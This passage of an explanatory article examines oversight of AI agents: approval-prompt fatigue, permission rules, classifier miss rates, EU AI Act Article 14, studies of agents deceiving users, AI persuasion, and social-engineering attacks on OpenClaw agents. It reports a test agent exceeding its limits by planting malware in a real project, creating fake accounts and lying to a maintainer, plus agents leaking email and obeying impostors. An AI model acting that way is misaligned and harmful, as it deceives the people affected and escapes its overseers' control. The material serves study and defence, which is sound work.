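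Each prompt also makes later ones less valuable, because d falls as prompts accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with every request and found that asking more often can be less safe. In the model, the safest policy was to ask about fewer than all actions. The paper did not test these results on people.

The same illustrative numbers show why. Over 100 actions, the expected loss is $500. Assume, crudely, that a reviewer catches 17 per cent of the harm in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent in the rest. Reviewing all 100 actions then prevents $55 of the loss and costs $25. If software instead sends her only the ten most suspicious actions, and they include all the harmful ones, she catches 17 per cent of the total harm, which prevents $85 of the loss and costs $2.50. The software could miss about a third of the harmful actions before she prevented less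 loss than by reviewing everything.

### Fewer prompts, or a plan instead

Letting users write rules in advance may reduce the number of approval prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten that a model had flagged, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

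The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also reduced protection. The group that wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreach, compared with 60 per cent for people who reviewed every action and 54 per cent for those with the model's help. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. Seeing fewer prompts did not make them more careful, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Having written rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan did not test this explanation.

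The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra participants only for the rules group, so assignment was not fully random, and the difference from the model-assisted group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some participants may simply have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Still, people who saw every prompt blocked 60 per cent, far more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described consequences in plain language, overreach was common, and the study took about 11 minutes.

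An agent can also ask less often by seeking approval for a plan instead of each action. One approval can then replace dozens of prompts, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But the user approves the plan before the agent has read anything from outsiders. In the invoice example, the original plan was fine, and the agent departed from it after reading the vendor's note. Plan approval therefore needs a check that compares later actions with the plan, particularly since developers tend to assume that the agent followed it.

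### Prompts that state consequences

Consequence statements address the lack of information more directly, but they slow people down and make them refuse more legitimate requests. If the rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment held when only one request in a thousand was harmful, replacing the conventional prompt with a consequence statement would lead people to catch 0.31 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones per thousand requests. If each harmful action loses $5,000, the extra catches are worth about $1,540 and the extra reading costs about $140. The change therefore saves money only if a wrongful refusal costs less than about $24, which is probably true for supplier payments, where a refusal means a phone call.

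The statement must also be correct. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, their monitor identified 107 of 120 scripted violations. When it blocked actions without human review, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another, while each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The monitor performed noticeably worse with incomplete records. The researchers warn that a confident but mistaken summary could itself cause automation bias, and they propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to see whether reviewers notice.

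Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records what changes. A second model then reads a short report of the changes alongside the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

Caper let harm through in 7.8 per cent of 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, compared with at least 35.3 per cent for each of six existing systems. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 1 per cent of the twins. The researchers built this test themselves. One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode with a different model as its classifier, so the result does not measure the product Anthropic sells. Caper also works only where software can undo the action, so a firm can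 rehearse a file deletion this way but not a bank transfer.

### Checks timed by a decision model

When an agent doesn't ask before each action, the user often has to check everything at the end, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work. If each step is 90 per cent reliable, a ten-step task succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents. Participants typically checked the result and, if something was wrong, looked for the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the work.

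Their model calculates the expected time from the last verified step i if the next check comes at step j. In simplified form it is

T(i, j) = confirmation + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redoing + T\*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m between i and j where the first error could occur, and T\* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The program starts from the last step and works backwards, finding the next check that minimizes expected time from each step. In one five-step example, the steps succeed 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent of the time, and every unit of human or agent work takes the same time. After the first step, the best schedule checks steps 2, 3 and 5 but not step 4.

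Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with a single check at the end, using 48 participants and simulated agents. The intermediate checks cut average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. Completion time fell by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5 per cent when it came late.

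Time is the only loss the model counts. It assumes the agent can redo a bad step, but redoing a bank transfer doesn't recover money already sent, and the researchers suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. The model also assumes a person who checks will recognise an error. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, some of them ambiguous. If people caught errors at the rates Anthropic measured, checks would be much less useful than the model assumes.

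### Automatic classifiers

Auto mode uses fixed rules to approve some actions, such as reading files and editing them within the project, and sends the rest to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier's fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for a persuasive agent or text planted by an outsider to influence the decision.

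The March version of the classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

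False alarms do less damage in auto mode than they do with human reviewers. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 40 wrong blocks and eight or nine correct ones. A person who got these alerts might start to ignore them. Auto mode sends them to the agent instead, which looks for another way to do the task. The user hears about a block only if the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

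The objection that the classifier only shifts users' overtrust from the agent to itself is partly right. Making auto mode the default encourages people to stop checking, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. A classifier also makes the same mistake for every user, so an attacker who finds a gap can exploit it repeatedly.

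Moving trust to a more reliable reviewer reduces overtrust. In Anthropic's experiment, people missed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11 per cent. At those rates, agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than under human review. An operator can also test a classifier on thousands of planted commands before relying on it, which is hardly possible with a human reviewer such as a bookkeeper.

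This argument depends on the miss rate. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which auto mode's classifier missed as many as 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped, and 36.8 per cent of actions were beyond its scope. At 81 per cent, it would be barely better than Anthropic's testers. The two figures come from different sets of actions, and an operator can't tell from either how the classifier would perform on the operator's own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the small firm, that would mean letting software clear routine payments and having the bookkeeper review new bank details.

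### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers will also have to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's limits, to override or stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to COBALT's *digital omnibus on ai*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are generally exempt unless somebody substantially modifies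 them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but lets the Commission limit how the article applies to some products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

An agent that screens job applicants would therefore fall under Article 14, while one that pays suppliers' bills probably would not. The article sets no minimum catch rate. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a notice or a training course, but training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in the earlier experiments. Technical standards may determine whether such measures count as effective oversight, but COBALT describes those standards as still in development. A regulator could use planted commands like those in Anthropic's experiment to measure how effective the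 oversight is.

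## How agents deceive the people who rely on them

An approval prompt helps only if the agent's account of its work is true. That account can be false for different reasons, and the small firm could encounter all of them.

Hidden instructions in a supplier's bill might lead a firm's own agent to tell the bookkeeper that altered bank details match the ones on file. Researchers call this agent-mediated deception, in which an attacker compromises an agent that then misleads its own user. A fraudster might also set up his own agent to write to hundreds of firms while posing as their suppliers. This agent deceives strangers on its user's behalf, without having been compromised. An agent that nobody has attacked or told to lie may also deceive someone because a lie helps to finish the task, for example by inventing the owner's approval so that a payment goes through.

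A defence against one of these may not work against another. Screening documents for planted instructions could protect the firm's agent, but it wouldn't stop the fraudster, who writes his agent's instructions himself, or an agent that deceives people without being told to.

### Why people suspect delegated work less

Most office workers have learned some caution about unexpected emails. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that agent-mediated deception bypasses this caution. Someone who opens an unsolicited email is judging whether it is safe, while someone who has given an agent a task mainly wants to know whether it is done. The attacker also deceives the agent rather than approaching the user directly, so the user hears the false statement from an assistant she chose.

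Suppose a thief wants the firm to pay a supplier's bills into his own account. If he emails the bookkeeper, his message arrives unexpectedly, from an address she can inspect, with a request that benefits the sender. If he misleads the reading agent instead, the new account number appears in a payment summary she was expecting, in the usual format and among correct figures. The agent has removed the signs of a scam by turning the thief's message into its own report. Li and colleagues add that fluent, confident output makes a source seem credible, and that a conversational style leads people to apply social rules of trust to software.

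The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, since no participant received the same deception by email. People are also partly right to be less suspicious of an agent, because its summaries are usually right, at least until outsiders influence them.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues measured how often people notice that an agent is misleading them. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with a working email client, CVs and a full code repository, and recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers. Each participant completed three of nine tasks with the help of agents, in about 40 minutes. The researchers put an attack in every task and grouped the attacks by whether the user relies on the agent to perceive, remember or act correctly.

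| Target | Agent's task | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | An odd spelling in a letter |
| Perception | Choose the best job applicant | Invented merits for one candidate |
| Perception | Write a medical report | A depression score that is far too high |
| Perception | Assess a candidate's code | A flawed evaluation |
| Perception | Research a question online | Made-up citations, with the search tool switched off |
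| Memory | Recommend a software package | A malicious package |
| Memory | Book an appointment and a flight | Health details in the flight booking |
| Memory | Answer emails | Personal data sent out and the evidence deleted |
| Action | Compare transport prices | A rival's fare raised by $10 |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9 per cent of the researchers' trial runs with that model, so nearly every participant faced a real deception. The figure does not measure how easily an outsider can compromise a current agent.

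Each participant saw one of three warnings. A static notice appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder placed a small icon and a caution beside every reply. An interrupting alert stopped the work when the agent produced suspicious output, until the participant acknowledged the alert. The researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable and, if so, what.

Participants perceived something wrong in 8.6 per cent of cases with the static notice, 20.0 per cent with the reminder and 25.0 per cent with the alert. They correctly identified the attack in 2.7 per cent of cases with the static notice and, it seems, 17.2 per cent with the alert, although the paper at one point calls these last two figures perception rates.

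The paper describes these figures as shares of users, but the arithmetic fits shares of tasks. With the static notice, for example, participants noticed something in 47 of 549 tasks, or 8.6 per cent. Across the whole study, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed something. Most participants still missed the attack, but not as many as "8.6 per cent of participants" suggests.

The paper's conflicting group sizes are a more serious problem. Its text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall perception rate of 14.1 per cent fits the tables, since nearly equal groups would have produced about 18 per cent. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never split people 183, 60 and 60. If the researchers recruited much of the static-notice group separately, its members may have differed from the others in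 more than the warning they saw.

If the tables are right, both the reminder and the alert beat the static notice by more than chance would easily explain. The difference between the reminder (36 of 180 tasks) and the alert (45 of 180) is much less certain, with a p-value of about 0.26 on a simple test. The perception rates therefore give little reason to prefer an interrupting alert to a reminder.

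The study counted participants who answered "unsure" as having perceived the attack. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms, and a warning that only made people nervous would have looked like a success. The identification rates are some evidence that the warning did more than that, since nervousness alone doesn't help anyone describe an attack. But the alert appeared at the suspicious output, so it also showed people where to look. A deployed agent would need software to recognise such output. That software would miss some attacks and interrupt some harmless work, and repeated interruptions lead to the approval fatigue described earlier.

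Some attacks were hard to perceive even for careful participants. The email agent deleted the evidence, and participants could detect the inflated fare only by checking the price elsewhere. They had less excuse for missing the attack in the medical report, because they could have recalculated the score from the patient's answers. Participants rated that attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet perceived it in only 7.3 per cent of cases.

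Li and colleagues conclude that people know when a task is risky but do not act on that knowledge. In their sample questionnaire, however, participants learn of the manipulation from the same question in which they rate its severity. If the other tasks used the same format, the ratings reflect hindsight rather than what participants thought while working.

### Are experts easier to deceive?

With the static notice, IT and technical professionals perceived 6.8 per cent of the attacks and other users 9.6 per cent. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and assume the process behind it is sound.

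They report no significance test for the gap. The percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342, and if the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The gap is in the same direction for the other two warnings, but the p-value for all three combined is about 0.22. The researchers also steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the coding and medical tasks, so the experts may have faced attacks that were harder to spot.

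In a related and statistically significant result, people with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6 per cent of attacks, compared with 10.7 per cent for those with less education (p = 0.0028). But an advanced degree doesn't necessarily mean technical expertise, and the steering may have affected this comparison too. Technical experts did no better than other people in this study, but it is unclear whether they did worse.

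### Six patterns behind the misses

Li and colleagues identify six patterns of thinking from participants' comments. The most basic is task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for signs of danger. Only 24 per cent of those who received the static notice were aware of it.

Other participants checked the agent's work only at first. One student looked at the first few results and trusted the agent after those matched. This partial verification works fairly well against an agent that makes errors throughout its work, but badly against an attacker who changes one item. If one payment in a batch of 20 has a false account number, a bookkeeper who checks only the first three has a 15 per cent chance of finding it.

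In utility override, people know about a risk and accept it because the agent saves them so much work. In algorithmic adherence, they treat good performance as proof of safety. The bookkeeper would be doing this if she assumed that an agent so good at reading handwriting would also notice fraud. In vigilance degradation, people check the agent's work less after good experiences with it. In transparency preference, they tend to see warnings as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

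The researchers think these patterns reinforce each other until people stop judging the output. This resembles the decline in checking among regular users of agents, but the evidence here is comments from a single session. The paper doesn't follow anyone through the whole sequence or count how many people showed each pattern.

The evidence on what protects people is also mixed. People who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust in AI than those who did not (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), and more of them had previously had a bad experience with AI (81 per cent against 65 per cent). Li and colleagues attribute their noticing the attack to a sceptical "security mindset". But in another of their analyses, initial trust made almost no difference, as less trusting people noticed attacks at a rate of 8.2 per cent and the rest at 8.3 per cent.

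Trust during the task was a much stronger predictor. People who reported little trust in the agent's work noticed 23.2 per cent of attacks, against 7.0 per cent for the others. But participants rated their trust after the task, so noticing an attack may have caused some of the distrust.

### When a warning reassures

Many participants who missed the attack trusted AI more after the experiment, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert had improved his "overall sense of safety". An alert suggests that the system is looking for problems, so a user who gets a correct alert but misses the attack may wrongly conclude that the system has dealt with it.

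User satisfaction is a poor test of a warning. Li and colleagues argue that people value a useful interruption, because the alert group rated the experience most pleasant. But within that group, people who had missed the attack gave an average rating of 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 from those who had noticed something. A company that chose warnings by customer satisfaction might choose one that mostly reassures people who have just been deceived.

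Compared with the static notice, the alert raised perception from 6.3 to 40 per cent for cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 per cent for web research, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for transport prices and from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A participant can reread a letter or open a citation in seconds, but finding a false fare or a deceptive email takes much more work. The alert group had 60 people, and each of its percentages is based on about 20 of them, so 40 per cent is about eight people and 15 per cent about three.

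Still, the explanation fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that reviewers of approval prompts caught more harmful requests when the interface gave them the relevant facts. The bookkeeper would know exactly what to check if an alert showed the old and new account numbers side by side, with the supplier's telephone number from the firm's own records. If the alert said only that a payment "may be suspicious", she would have to work most of this out herself.

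Li and colleagues also propose using simulated attacks as training. More than 90 per cent of those who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers did not test whether this intention lasted. Training did little to help with automation bias, so it would be unwise to count on it.

### Agents that persuade strangers

The targets of a fraudster's agent never delegated anything to it, so it has to win them over through what it writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models persuade people in writing, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

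In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They talked with either an AI system or a human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
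|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The 56 expert human debaters, who included four world champions, competed for a top prize of £1,000. They chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

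The lead seems to come mostly from how much the AI systems write. They wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

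People were also bad at recognising the inaccurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. This result is probably the most useful one to a fraudster, and it suggests that warning people to watch for falsehoods would not protect them much.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as low as 1.5 pence or as high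 as 11.6 pence.

The experiments did not involve fraud. The charity was real, the money was a small windfall, and participants were paid to keep talking, so nobody had a strong reason to be suspicious. A fraudster has to get a stranger to answer and then to part with their own money, perhaps thousands of pounds, while a bank or a colleague may step in. The fraudster's agent would have to keep up a false identity, whereas the researchers instructed the model to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. The experiments also do not show whether a commercial model would agree to impersonate a supplier.

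After about ten months, the AI systems' influence on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation. This decline matters less for fraud than for politics, because a fraud victim has to be deceived only until the money is sent.

The thief may not need an AI that persuades better than a human. Even at human speed, the AI systems matched coached debaters, and a thief who could never hire one such debater could run many of these conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI could remove one limit on scams, the shortage of human workers, though they did not measure this. The small firm's best protection is a rule that nobody changes a supplier's bank details without calling the supplier on a number already on file, because this works even if the bookkeeper believes the message.

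### Invented identities in a safety test

In July 2026, agents deceived people without an attacker or fraudster directing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

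The most serious sequence began when an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly linked a real software developer to the challenge because his email domain matched one in the test system's network records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent concluded that getting malicious code into his open-source project would help it reach its target. It created a GitHub account and proposed a change containing hidden malware.

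Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. The agent altered the code to look harmless and denied the accusation. It then joined the discussion from a second account it had created, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent also sent emails under invented names to press for the change, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

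An agent that makes a false statement may be mistaken rather than deceptive, as Replit's coding agent may have been when it told Jason Lemkin that he could not recover his database. The evidence of deception is stronger in the case shown in a diagram from AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Incident Report* with a summary of the model's reasoning. According to the summary, the agent delayed the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it would look like independent feedback. An agent's stated reasons can be unreliable, but in this case the stated plan matches what the agent did.

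The false support nearly worked. SC Media reports that Demir told Reuters he began to doubt himself after both accounts disagreed with him. A second reviewer's agreement makes a claim more reliable only if the two reviewers are different. Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help analyse it and confirmed that it was malicious. This settled the matter because the result didn't depend on anyone's word. Carrier Management (2026), which carried the Reuters interview, quotes him as saying that he had taken the agent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me".

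### How far the agent acted unprompted

Nobody instructed the agent to deceive people, but the test conditions made deception easier. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The instructions did not rule out social engineering. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but says this cannot be the full explanation because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

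Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. That seems fair, since hacking was the task. It is less clear that anyone should have expected the invented reviewer, although human hackers often deceive people, and a model could have learned the tactic from accounts of their attacks.

AISI doesn't know whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's reasoning sometimes suggested that it did, and sometimes that it thought it was still inside the exercise. If it believed the maintainer was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence that the model would knowingly deceive a person, but the danger to the maintainer was the same.

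Ten runs out of 122 is also a poor estimate of how often agents do this. AISI did not set out to measure this, most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions left by an earlier one, so the runs were not independent. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presents the incident as part of a growing problem of control, but AISI is only now reviewing its past evaluations for similar cases. Until it finishes, nobody can tell how much of the apparent growth comes from people checking more closely for such behaviour.

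Controlled tests can show more clearly what makes deception more likely. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test cases across 28 professional scenarios. Each case has a neutral version and one with an added inducement, which can be pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The inducements increased deception across the nine leading models tested, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral version. The researchers compare what an agent does with facts stated in the task to try to separate deception from inability. The AISI agents arguably faced both pressure, from a seemingly impossible task, and opportunity, from open internet access.

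Operators can reduce both. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. In July, general security monitoring raised the alarm only on the 28th, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. Clearer instructions might also help, though an agent may not follow them, as with Lemkin's code freeze. In the small firm, the owner could require that approvals for large payments reach the bank through a channel the agent cannot write to, so that the bank would not act on an approval the agent invented.

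## How outsiders talk an agent into acting against those it serves

A stranger who wants something from an AI agent can ask for it. If the small firm's payment system has an email address, anyone can write to it posing as the owner, a supplier in a hurry or a customer with a grievance. This is social engineering aimed at the agent, and it requires no hidden instructions and very little technical skill.

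### What these conversations exploit

A human clerk who receives an odd request in the boss's name can compare it with what they know of the boss or ask in person, but an agent has little besides the text of the message. Many chat services let people choose their own display names, so a name doesn't prove who sent a message. Unless the agent also receives a fixed account number and knows which number belongs to its operator, it can only infer who is writing from the name and tone.

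Agents also lack what *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes to each. The operator's instructions may say who the operator is, but the model can't verify this and reads the instructions alongside everyone else's messages. The researchers found that agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, most recent or most coercive.

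An agent's suspicion of an outsider is held mostly in the text in its context. Earlier warnings and refusals there probably make further refusals more likely, but a new session starts without them, except for any the agent saved to memory. An outsider whom the agent has just refused can therefore open a new session and try again.

Training on human feedback may add to the problem, because raters tend to prefer helpful, considerate replies. A model that has learned to respond to distress by apologizing and offering something will do the same for a manipulator. Shapira and colleagues suspect this explains one of their cases, and Anthropic suspects something similar about an agent that ran a shop, described below, but neither tested the explanation.

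### How *Agents of Chaos* worked

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents and had 20 AI researchers interact with them for two weeks, encouraging the researchers to try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat, memory and tools. Each agent had a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to keep it from reaching anyone's personal files. It also had stored files, an email account, an account on the chat service Discord, and unrestricted use of a shell, the text interface for running programs. It could rewrite the files that held its own instructions.

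Four of the agents, including Ash and Jarvis, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to work unprompted, but these agents rarely did so and usually asked people for instructions. Most of the actions described below were therefore responses to someone's message.

### Urgency and the 124 email records

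A researcher with no authority over the agent Ash got it to hand over other people's email. One of the researcher's messages had in fact arrived empty. The researcher complained in chat, rejected each remedy Ash suggested and accused it of breaching privacy. Ash apologised. The researcher then said that time was running out and that a list of recent emails would be the quickest way to solve the problem. Ash returned 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, Ash also supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

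Urgency helped make this request look like part of a repair, but outsiders often succeeded without it. Doug and Mira listed directories and transferred files for a researcher who gave no clear reason, and they refused mainly requests that looked obviously suspicious. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its operator, but revealed the operator's private email address while refusing.

### A secret inside an ordinary email

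The agent Jarvis managed an invented person's mailbox, where the researchers had planted emails containing a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused an outsider's request for the Social Security number, but sent the full, unredacted emails when the outsider asked for those instead. It had at first listed only six emails, but when asked to check for omissions, it found 18 conversations, including another with sensitive contents.

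The refusal seems to have depended on what the request mentioned, not on what the reply would contain. An operator who tests an agent by asking for a password and gets a refusal may therefore wrongly conclude that the password is safe, when the agent would still forward an email that contains it.

### Guilt and growing concessions

Another case began with a justified complaint. Ash had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher dismissed this and each later concession as inadequate.

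Ash showed the researcher the document, removed names and research details from its memory files, and agreed to leave the chat server. It offered to delete its entire main memory file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate, and still refused when the researcher made forgiveness conditional on deletion. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to stop and answered whenever somebody new addressed it.

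Ash seems to have had no instructions or training on how to judge when it had done enough. Removing the researcher's name from the post would have been a proportionate remedy, but Ash treated the researcher's continued distress as evidence that it owed more.

After more than an hour, Ash's operator wrote that the server belonged to Ash and that Ash should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. Ash clearly gave the operator's word more weight than the outsider's once the operator spoke, but operators use agents so that they don't have to follow every conversation. In an earlier case, Ash reset its email software to protect an outsider's secret. It asked the outsider to confirm the reset but did not ask the operator, who then had to reinstall the software. Ash reported the email deleted, but it was still on the provider's server.

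### A copied name in a new channel

Ash readily obeyed its operator, so an outsider who could pass as the operator would have the same control over it. When a researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, Ash refused and referred such requests to its operator. The researcher then adopted the operator's display name in the same channel. A Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes, and Ash noticed the mismatch and refused again.

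The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the copied name. This channel did not include the earlier conversation or its warnings. Ash had access to the user ID there too, but accepted the name without checking the ID. It followed orders to delete its stored memory and instructions, change its name and give the researcher administrative access.

The agent had run the right check minutes or hours earlier. It failed because nothing required it to run the check every time. An agent that checks only when a conversation looks suspicious will miss an impostor who seems legitimate.

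### Where the agents held firm

The researchers also report five cases in which agents resisted. One researcher tried to make an agent broadcast disguised instructions to other agents. The researcher also put similar instructions in an image and entered text styled as system commands. The agent refused all of these, including more than 14 versions of the fake commands. Ash declined to forge an email's sender address despite flattery and assurances that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had disclosed the mailbox's contents, refused to alter the stored emails directly, although the outsider pointed out that it was technically able to.

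The requests that failed had a recognisable sign of wrongdoing, such as a forged address or a tampered record, while those that succeeded looked more like office work. An agent that recognises attacks by their appearance will catch most crude ones but often miss a request that differs from a legitimate one only in who is making it.

Doug and Mira also resisted a purely social attack. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their operator and saying a thief had taken over the operator's accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. However, they confirmed the operator's identity by asking him through his Discord account, which the email said the thief controlled. If the story had been true, the thief would have answered. The two agents then treated their agreement as additional evidence, even though both had relied on the same account.

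In the remaining case, Doug refused an outsider's request to move a file while Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the outsider was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying. The researchers found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so a later session might have started without it.

### What the study cannot show

The study set out to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example of each, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail. Unsuccessful attempts were not all recorded, and several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an operator before one succeeded. Comparing the 11 main cases with the five failed attempts would therefore give a meaningless failure rate.

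The study also does not show whether Kimi K2.5 or Claude is safer, because the researchers did not test both models against the same attacks. The four main cases above all involved agents running Kimi K2.5, but agents running that model also resisted attacks, and agents running Claude complied with outsiders' file requests.

The most serious objection is that the researchers went against OpenClaw's security advice on two points: its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. They also gave the agents far more freedom than the default settings allow. A private chat that admitted only the operator would have prevented the copied-name attack. But an agent that handles a firm's correspondence has to read strangers' emails, so restricting the chat would solve only part of the problem.

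### Phishing an agent by email

Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain secrets or access. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data-security vendor Varonis, reports four simulated phishing attacks on an OpenClaw agent that handled a company mailbox filled with realistic but invented data. Varonis tested the agent with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of instructions. According to *Susceptible to phishing attacks*, a news article about the tests, the generic set contained the defaults, and the strict set added explicit rules for detecting phishing and verifying identity.

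| What the email sought | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
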